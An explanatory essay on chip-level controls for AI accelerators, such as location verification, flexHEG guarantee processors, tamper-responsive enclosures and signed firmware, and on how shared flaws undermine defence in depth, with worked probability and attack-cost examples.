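# Defence in depth and destructive responses in chip-level controls on AI hardware

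## What chip-level controls protect, and from whom

A chip-level control is a mechanism in or around an AI chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed such controls to enforce export rules and domestic AI law, and to let rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty. The chip's owner may want to defeat the control, and often keeps the chip on its own premises. Many designs therefore rely on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that an attacker must all defeat. Some add a destructive response, in which the chip irreversibly erases its secret data or burns out its own circuits when it detects interference.

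The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company NVIDIA designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Meta used 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for its Llama 3 model, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of a variant with slower connections for its V3 model. Those models date from 2024, and the largest fleets have since grown well past 100,000 chips.

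Governments look to chips because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but an accelerator is a physical object that a seller can withhold. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule covering only those chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Chip use can also be detected and measured. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that large training runs draw a lot of power, and that the number of arithmetic operations gives regulators a rough measure of a model's capability.

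The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but enforcement has been weak after the sale because exporters and officials have had no reliable way to know who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. By September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered it indisputable that buyers were diverting AI chips to China and other unauthorised destinations.

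### What a chip could report or refuse

The most modest control is to have a chip report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a short message and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look nearer, so a few well-placed servers can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges such a system affordable and useful for generating leads, but with significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

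Some location reporting already happens. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPU capacity, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Because it relies on software that the customer installs, it is better at helping owners prove compliance than at constraining those who want to hide their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

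A chip could also attest to its workload by issuing hard-to-fake evidence of what it has computed. A developer might use this evidence to show a regulator that a model's training stayed under a set number of operations, without handing over the model or the data.

The strictest control is to make the chip unable to run without an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of work. Governments could also combine controls. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips must securely attest to their location in order to function.

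All of these depend on cryptographic signing. A device signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves only that it was made with that secret key and that nobody has altered the message since. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, another device can use it to answer location checks from an approved country while the chip works elsewhere. To avoid this risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes dropping the stored key and recognising each GPU by its physical quirks. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

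Signing also protects firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components. At start-up, a chip with secure boot checks its firmware for the manufacturer's signature and runs it only if the check passes. This stops an owner from just installing a version without the control, but an owner with laboratory equipment can sometimes bypass the check. In the most common physical attack, the attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. The check can then wrongly pass if the chip has no defence against such glitches.

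### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed design for closing this gap is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the design, published in April 2025.

The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out, checks them against a rule, and signs a statement of the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a certificate that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train, without revealing the true number. The processor's firmware could also enforce a rule by blocking forbidden work. The chip's owner might set that rule, or updates might require signatures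 from a quorum of states. The design is meant to be open source, so that each party can look for hidden means of surveillance or control. This worry has a precedent in the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in back door for government officials.

The secure enclosure is a protective barrier around the chip, the circuit board or a whole rack of servers. Such barriers can work in different ways.

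Tamper resistance makes interference slow, difficult or expensive, as the steel walls of a safe do. Tamper evidence makes interference visible to a later inspector. A torn foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle warns a buyer not to take the pills, though the seal is too weak to keep anyone out. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks for it and can act on what they find. Tamper response is an automatic action that a device takes when it senses interference. For example, some boxes that guards use to carry banknotes ruin the notes with ink when a robber forces the lid.

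Breaching the enclosure of a flexHEG device would wipe the secret information on both processors, including the signing key, so the device could no longer prove that its statements are genuine. The response could optionally also disable the accelerator permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuits that sense and respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

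All this remains a proposal. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG's version, among those that still need research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI development. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Until protected chips replace them, the unprotected chips already in use leave another gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that an evader could supplement tracked chips with older, unregistered ones.

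### Who would attack, and how many chips they need

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, especially on whether the risk of discovery would deter them. A covert adversary will break a rule only if the breach is likely to stay hidden, so a good seal and regular inspections may be enough of a deterrent. An overt adversary is willing to break the rule openly, and will cut the seal and refuse to admit inspectors.

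The number of chips matters as much. If an attacker spends a fixed sum *F* to find a way past the protection and a further *m* to apply it to each chip, defeating *n* chips costs *F* + *nm*. Suppose, for illustration, that the method costs $20 million to develop and $10,000 per chip to apply. An attacker who needs one chip pays little more than $20 million, while one who needs 10,000 pays $120 million, or $12,000 per chip, and must also find the technicians, equipment and time. A barrier that does little to stop the first attacker can therefore make the attack uneconomic for the second. But if the flaw is in software, *m* may be close to zero, and the size of the fleet then gives hardly any protection.

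Petrie and Aarne apply these distinctions to four settings. Under domestic oversight, an AI company holds the chips in its own data centres or rents them through a cloud provider, and a national regulator wants to know what the company does with them. The company is a covert adversary. It remains subject to the law, and any of its staff might talk, so it can bring only a few trusted people into a scheme to evade the controls. (Volkswagen involved dozens of employees in cheating emissions tests, which suggests that this limit is looser than one might hope.) If inspectors make random visits, the company can tamper only in ways that are hard to see, or with a few chips that it could plausibly report as lost. A few chips are of little use for a large secret training run, which may need thousands. The company would do better to look for a firmware flaw that it could pass off as an accident, or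 for a loosely worded rule.

When states use the controls to verify a treaty, the party that might cheat is a government with the chips on its own territory. It too is a covert adversary, since a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify, but it has far greater means. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working in secret. The harder problem they raise is that the same state may have helped to design or build the devices, and might, for example, have steered the enclosure towards a design that a particular kind of laser can defeat. Even so, a hidden training programme large enough to matter would usually require tampering with many chips, and the more chips a state opens, the more likely an inspector is to find one. Petrie and Aarne therefore think a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for verification. Ansari reaches a similar standard by analogy with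 International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

In treaty enforcement, the same government holds the same chips, but the control has to restrict what the government does in future, for instance by stopping any training run above an agreed size. The government may cheat quietly for a while, or it may one day renounce the treaty and openly set thousands of experts to work on the chips. It would then be an overt adversary, and evidence of tampering would give the other parties no new information. To escape a usage limit, it must unlock thousands of accelerators, perhaps millions, so the cost per chip becomes the main obstacle unless it finds a software flaw that unlocks them all. Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement for this case, triggered before the attacker can switch off the guarantee. The owner also has most to fear from the control itself in this case, because a rival state that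 had planted a back door could use it to sabotage the chips.

In the remaining setting, the holder of the chip is on the defending side. An AI developer wants to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from outside thieves and from rogue employees with access to the machines. One compromised device may be enough to expose them. Petrie and Aarne do not class these thieves as covert or overt, and the distinction matters little here, because even a thief who prefers to go unnoticed keeps the weights if the tampering is discovered later. The useful response is to erase the data and keys before the attacker can read them, and to alert the owner so that nobody puts the compromised machine back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, with an investigation if the signal stops. Destroying the processor as well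 would add much less than it does against a state that wants the processor itself.

None of the four settings requires an unbreakable device. Petrie and Aarne ask only that circumvention cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. It is uncertain whether today's hardware meets even that standard. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and that the cost of doing so for each additional device, the *m* in the sum above, is hard to estimate. Designers of chip-level controls must therefore decide how many layers are enough, and what the chip should do when an attacker breaches one, without knowing that cost.

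## When extra layers make an attack less likely to succeed

In defence in depth, an extra layer adds a lot of protection if it still works when the other layers fail, but very little if it fails along with them. For example, a burglar who has the key to one lock still has to find a way past a second lock of a different make, unless the same key opens both.

### Layers and doors

Nuclear engineers have worked out defence in depth in the most detail. In its *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it as a combination of "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. The agency calls the independent effectiveness of each level "a necessary element" of the method. By this standard, barriers that all fail for the same reason do not count as defence in depth, however many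 there are.

Defence in depth developed in stages, according to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) by INSAG, a group of experts that advises the head of the IAEA. Early designers put physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel itself, its metal cladding, the walls of the cooling circuit and the containment building. The barriers were unprotected, so engineers added levels of equipment and procedures to keep them intact. By the late 1980s there were five levels: preventing faults, catching them early, controlling accidents with safety systems, managing severe accidents, and protecting people off the site. INSAG adds that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one missing.

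Computer security borrowed the phrase "defence in depth". A company may put a firewall around its network, require a password on each machine and encrypt the files, so that a thief who gets through the firewall still has to get past the password and the encryption. But it is harder to make layers independent against intruders than against accidents. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the fences and walls around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because each one only detects or delays an intruder and all of them rely on somebody responding. If the guards never come, an extra fence only makes the theft take longer. A chip with many tamper sensors and a single circuit that acts on their alarms has the same weakness.

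Adding a layer lowers an attacker's chances because the attacker must defeat it as well as the others. Some protections that look like layers instead guard separate routes to the same target, and the attacker needs to defeat only one. Suppose a chip keeps its signing key in encrypted memory inside a sealed enclosure. These are two layers, because a thief must open the enclosure and then break the encryption. If the chip also has a debugging port and a firmware updater, and either can read out the key, the thief needs only one of them. If there are *n* such routes, and the thief succeeds on each with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Adding routes therefore raises the thief's chances, from 0.1 with one route to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 with three, if *p* is 0.1.

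Attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must guard them all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that chip designers can reverse this by scattering thousands of small circuits through an accelerator, each of which blocks some essential operation unless it has received a valid licence. A thief would have to get past every circuit without damaging the chip. However, the large number of circuits adds little protection if the same method works on all of them.

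### The product rule and the shared flaw

Call the layers A, B and C. The chance that an attacker defeats all three is always

P(A) × P(B, given that A has fallen) × P(C, given that A and B have fallen).

If the layers are independent, defeating one does not change the probability of defeating the next. The probability of defeating all three is then the product of their separate probabilities (the product rule). If an attacker can defeat each layer with probability 0.1, this probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

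The rule is attractive because mediocre parts can combine to give strong protection. Another advantage, according to INSAG, is that when levels are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can see it fail occasionally and measure how often. A single barrier that has to hold 999 times in 1,000 is much harder to check.

Now let the layers share a flaw. Each still falls with probability 0.1, but 0.02 of that comes from a single weakness that brings down all three together. It might be a bug in code that they all use, or a stolen key that they all accept. In the remaining 98% of cases the layers fall independently, each with some probability *q*. To keep each layer's overall figure at 0.1, *q* must satisfy

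0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.1, so *q* = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816.

The chance that all three fall is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205.

This is about twenty times worse than the figure from the product rule, although testing any one layer on its own would give the same result as before. The same calculation gives the following totals for other numbers of layers.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fall, if independent | Chance that all fall, with the shared flaw |
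|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0265 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 |

A fourth layer cuts the risk tenfold if it fails independently of the others, but by only about 2% if it shares their flaw. Adding more layers with the same flaw cannot bring the risk below 0.02. The designer would do much better to find a fourth layer that the flaw does not affect. If an attacker also has a 0.1 probability of defeating that layer, the total risk drops from 0.0205 to about 0.002.

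Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw, event or attack defeats several layers at once. INSAG's examples are fires, floods and earthquakes, which can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Plants keep their backup systems physically apart to guard against these hazards. Distance doesn't protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance, so for those INSAG prescribes diversity, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way.

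INSAG's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) returns to the problem for small modular reactors, several of which may stand on one site and share a control room or a cooling pool. Regulators might set safety limits on the assumption that only one module fails at a time, but an earthquake could make several fail at once. A fleet of identical AI chips has the same problem on a far larger scale.

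In the worked example, nearly all of the risk comes from the 0.02, which is the number a designer is least able to estimate. INSAG lists common-cause effects and software reliability among the things that probabilistic methods handle badly. Anyone who gives a very small probability of defeating a layered chip should therefore explain what they assumed about shared flaws.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

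One way to avoid shared flaws is to have different people build each layer. Software engineers have tested a version of this, called N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who proposed the method with a colleague, conjectured that separate teams would rarely make errors that coincide.

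Software redundancy was modelled on spare hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study led by David Eckhardt, explains why the analogy might not hold. Parts that wear out generally fail independently, so a spare helps a great deal. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and a second team writing the same program may make the same ones.

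John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the conjecture. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a Pascal program, from the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the students had tested their own work, each program had to pass 200 further trial inputs. Each program got a different 200, so that this screening would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits was wrong.

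In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, or 700 inputs in the million. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and warned that reliability estimates must take dependent errors into account.

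Avizienis and several former students criticized the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One criticism was that students working casually on a class project had written poor programs, and that a more disciplined process would have avoided this. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Another criticism was that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They replied that UCLA's own 64-page specification left less room because it dictated the algorithms.

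The critics' best evidence was a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. In their own data, the faults behind these shared failures were often quite different and sat in unrelated parts of the code. The critics had not tested whether failures coincided. Eckhardt's NASA group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test this with 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

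Given the NASA result, I think Knight and Leveson were right in this argument, but their data also show that redundancy helps.

 

Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the product rule would give a far lower rate, roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, giving them the original specification and accepting 48 of the resulting programs, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Using different languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint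 failures within each language, so nearly the same inputs must have caused them in all three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same across 224 problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the gain they would have had if their failures had been independent, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. Mixing models helped more than changing the language or the wording of the request.

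Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why isolating the teams is not enough. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. Two isolated teams both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The product rule gives only the first term. It omits the second, the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all teams' programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails with probability 0.005, and the product rule predicts joint failure with probability 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, a hundred times higher.

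If the two programs come from different methods, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂ replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, because the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. When it is negative, both programs fail on the same input less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Layers of protection on a chip are diverse when a method of attack that works on one is of little use against the next. If two enclosures come from rival firms, the same laser may defeat both. An enclosure and a licence check make a better pair, because opening the enclosure does not help an attacker forge a signature, provided that the signing key is kept elsewhere. The layers should also not share a power supply, a clock, a code library or a trusted insider. Petrie applies this principle to the off-switch circuits by varying their cryptography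 and having some use none.

Tests can expose a shared flaw but cannot rule one out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, and a single test machine would need about 114,000 years to run that long.

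### Attackers choose, learn and repeat

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and the programs failed together on about one in 800. An attacker chooses the inputs, so one who knew an input that caused a joint failure could use it every time.

An attacker also chooses the route, so the cost of an attack is the total cost of defeating every layer on the cheapest route. If defeating the enclosure and the chip's internal checks costs $50 million, but bribing someone to hand over the licence-signing key costs $5 million, the attack costs $5 million, and strengthening the enclosure or the checks does not raise that figure. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the signing keys would bypass the off-switch, and suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

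Attackers can learn from failure as well. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Layered defences are weakened in the same way when attackers can work on one layer at a time and see which ones they have defeated. Even without such feedback, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed. An attack that succeeds with probability 0.001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A chip's owner can make those attempts in private, on spare chips, for years.

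The last difference is that attacks can be repeated. A pump failure in one reactor usually leaves the pumps elsewhere running, but a method that works on one chip will often work on every chip of that design. A 10% chance of defeating a layer may therefore mean a 10% chance of losing nearly all the chips, rather than the loss of a tenth of them.

### What an unlocked chip costs

Because attackers can choose and repeat their methods, the cost of an attack is often a more useful measure than its probability of success. The sum *F* + *nm* in the previous section included research and labour, but not the price of the chips or the loss of those that the attacker ruins.

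Let *F* be the one-off cost of research, *N* the number of chips attacked, *c* the cost of the work on each chip, *V* the price of a chip and *s* the share that survive in working order. The attacker spends *F* + *N*(*c* + *V*) in total and ends up with *sN* usable chips. Dividing one by the other gives the cost of each usable chip:

(*F*/*N* + *c* + *V*) / *s*.

Take *F* = $50 million, *N* = 100,000, *c* = $500, *V* = $30,000 and *s* = 0.9. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published reliable figures for a real attack. Research comes to $500 per chip, so the cost of each usable chip is

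($500 + $500 + $30,000) / 0.9 ≈ $34,400.

That is only about 15% more than the price of an ordinary chip. About $3,300 of the extra $4,400 is the purchase price of ruined chips. A response that destroys more chips during the attack would lower *s* and raise the cost further. The cost per chip is also higher when the attacker unlocks fewer chips. With only 1,000 to unlock, research alone costs $50,000 per chip, and each usable chip costs about $89,400.

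Layers raise the cost of an attack if each takes a different method to defeat. Suppose a chip has three such layers, and defeating each one takes $50 million of separate research and $500 of work per chip, and ruins a tenth of the chips that reach it. The attacker pays for all three, and only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the chips survive. Each usable chip then costs about $45,000. If one method defeats all three layers, the cost falls to about $34,400.

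The defender's aim is to raise the cost of the attack above the gain. A buyer who can get a smuggled chip without the control for $33,000 has no reason to pay $34,400 for an unlocked one, but a buyer with no other source might pay several times as much. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with $1 billion to spend, which the defender wants to stop from using 10,000 chips or more. With the inputs above, the project could unlock about 28,000. For research costs alone to hold it below 10,000, the defences would have to raise *F* to about $660 million.

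A covert adversary must also consider the risk of getting caught. Petrie and Aarne propose raising that risk through intelligence work, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made cheating less attractive even though verification was imperfect. It is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it.

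The time an attack takes might deter a government that expects AI to decide a war, even though the money may not. If one machine needs two days to attack each chip and the government has 50 machines, 100,000 chips will take it almost 11 years. A software flaw would remove that limit.

### When another layer does harm

Each added layer needs circuits, code and often privileged access to the rest of the chip, any of which may give an attacker a new way in. The three independent layers all fail with probability 0.001, and a fourth lowers this to 0.0001, a reduction of 0.0009. If the fourth layer has a bug that lets attackers bypass all the others, and the chance of their finding it is more than about 0.0009, the chip was safer without that layer. Where the layers already share the 0.02 flaw, a fourth of the same kind lowers the probability by only 0.0005, so an even smaller chance of attackers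 finding such a bug would make the chip less safe.

The designers of chip-level controls accept that extra layers have drawbacks. Petrie concedes that thousands of extra circuits could complicate a chip's physical design, and that flaws in them could block legitimate use. Petrie and Aarne consider running the same checks on guarantee processors from several manufacturers, but warn that this may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip. They also note that a larger enclosure has more surface in which to hide a flaw, and that an attacker who opens it reaches every accelerator inside. Adding sensors also increases the chance of a false trigger.

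The objection is weakest against layers that are small, simple and unable to override the others. A passive seal on a server rack runs no code and holds no keys, so it gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit. A monitoring processor that reads all data entering the accelerator and accepts remote updates needs much stronger justification, because it gives an attacker far more to exploit.

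## Layered defences proposed for AI accelerators

Researchers have proposed five layers of protection for AI accelerators: a guarded building, an enclosure around a rack or tray, a smaller enclosure around the chip, firmware that needs the manufacturer's signature, and checks built into the chip's own circuits. No accelerator on sale has all five. An attacker with enough time and equipment will probably get through some of them, so their combined strength depends on whether the method that defeats one also defeats the next.

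### The building

Guards, locked doors and cameras stop people from carrying chips out or bringing laboratory equipment in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), meant to protect model weights from theft, calls for buildings that meet US government rules for rooms holding classified information, with radio shielding, shielded racks and entrance vestibules that stop intruders from following employees inside. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and access logs to the statements the chips sign, and letting outside auditors check the result.

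This layer is the quickest to put in place. Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres usually have cameras already, and that the seals nuclear inspectors use would be fairly simple to adapt. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

The building protects the chips only if the people who run it want them protected, or at least let inspectors in. In the SL5 standard, the guards work for the AI developer and keep outsiders away, but this means they work for the attacker if the suspect is the developer or its government. The building and every layer inside it are also vulnerable to trusted employees, since someone who can switch off a camera may also service the racks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for guards and inspectors to confirm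 that equipment is correctly wired and installed, but does not rely on seals or signing keys as the only defence against tampering.

### Enclosures that sense a breach

An enclosure is meant to stop an attacker from probing or rewiring the hardware, even when the attacker owns the building that houses it. If nobody will inspect the enclosure, it must detect a breach itself.

One common sensor is a conductive mesh, in which a fine conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure walls and a circuit monitors its resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading. Another method, which O'Gara and colleagues call an anti-tamper radio, broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and records how they reflect. A hole or an inserted tool alters the pattern, so this method monitors the interior as well as the walls. However, researchers have used only metal probes to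 test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite, and a tool made of another material might be harder to detect. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes, which could indicate an attack that leaves the walls intact.

All these sensors need power, so an enclosure without a battery detects nothing while it is unplugged or in transit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering chips throughout shipping, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated.

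Cooling is a harder problem. Much of the research on secure hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater. If the barrier sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, the heat has to pass through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks the line of sight to the inside, with radio sensing to check that the foam's shape has not changed. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

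Maintenance is another difficulty, since ideally nobody would reopen a sealed enclosure. If, for illustration, 5% of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would average three or four failures annually, and the chance of a year with none would be 0.95^72, or about 2.5%. The owner could install spares and leave the dead chips in place. This approach suits NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, where the accelerators connect through central switches, better than the grid layout of Google's accelerators, where a single dead chip disrupts the routing of data.

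A chip-scale enclosure avoids some of these problems because the owner can replace a single failed unit and the manufacturer can fit it early in the supply chain. But it takes longer to develop because it must be tailored to each chip design. It also leaves the links between chips exposed, so the chip should encrypt the data it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with neighbouring GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA has since announced a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that encrypts the links among all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This encryption doesn't prevent the owner from opening the rack.

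The two sizes of enclosure work well together. Altering circuits on the chip itself probably requires a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, and an outer enclosure makes it harder to position the machine. The benefit shrinks if both enclosures use the same kind of mesh.

### Keys derived from the enclosure

An enclosure can also protect data while the power is off with a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from small, random differences between manufactured objects. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties. Each time the device starts, it measures its mesh, computes a key from the result and uses the key to decrypt the data inside. It never stores the key. If someone drills through the wall while the device is off, the measurements change and the device computes the wrong key. The calculation has to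 tolerate the small changes from heat and ageing, but not those from a hole.

Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe combining the two, with a measuring circuit that derives the key at start-up, then monitors for tampering and deletes the key and the decrypted data if it detects any. While the device runs, the key is also present in its wires and registers, so the enclosure must prevent anyone from reaching these without first destroying the PUF.

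The most serious limit is that one leak could unlock every device, even though each enclosure has its own key. To stop an attacker from using the chip, and not only from reading its data, the device must encrypt something that the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. But the same firmware may run on every chip of that model. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker would need to obtain it only once, perhaps from a rogue employee at the manufacturer.

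### Alarms that check each other

O'Gara and colleagues propose that anti-tamper methods check and trigger one another. For example, the mesh circuit, the radio sensor and the monitoring processor could exchange regular signals. If the mesh circuit stopped sending them, the radio sensor could start the tamper response even if its own readings were normal. An attacker who had learned to silence a mesh on the workbench would then trigger the response by doing the same in a complete device.

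The main advantage of cross-triggering is that attackers can no longer solve the system one piece at a time, as the thief in the previous section did with the clicking dials. It also removes the dependence on a single alarm circuit. With the same aim, Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each start the response independently.

Cross-triggering makes the layers less independent, because a fault in one sensor can set off the whole system, and an attacker who could forge the regular signals might keep all the alarms from triggering. The sensors should therefore detect tampering by different physical means and draw on separate power supplies, even though they share a response. It is uncertain how well any of this would work on an accelerator, because engineers have not extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on chips this fast and hot.

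### What FIPS 140 certifies

The best evidence that secure enclosures work comes from cryptographic modules, small devices that banks and governments use to store keys and sign messages. Accredited laboratories test these modules against the four levels of FIPS 140, the US government standard. At level 4, the highest, the enclosure must surround the module completely and be very likely to detect penetration from any direction. When it detects penetration, the module must immediately erase its unprotected keys. The module must also withstand, or respond safely to, abnormal voltages and temperatures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

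The certificate does not state the cost of breaking in. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, was not designed with nation-state attackers in scope. It also certifies that a module erases its keys, not that it disables its processor. A module could therefore pass even if its processor still worked perfectly afterwards, which would be acceptable for a bank but not for a treaty that limits how a state uses its chips. The standard was also written for devices that handle keys, which produce far less heat and move far less data than an accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest similar standards for AI hardware, with extra requirements for high performance and for side channels (unintended leaks of information, for example through a chip's power use).

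Past failures are another reason for caution. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge used a software flaw to extract keys from an older IBM module, the 4758, without opening its enclosure. Others have defeated certified devices by physical attack. The companies that sell level 4 modules publish little about how their enclosures work, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether newer ones would do better.

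### Signed firmware

Signed firmware protects against an attacker who tries to replace the chip's code without opening the hardware. Most of this protection comes from the signature check at start-up. Rollback protection also makes the chip refuse older versions, so an owner cannot reinstall one with a known flaw. Both depend on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret, the signed code being sound and the check running as designed.

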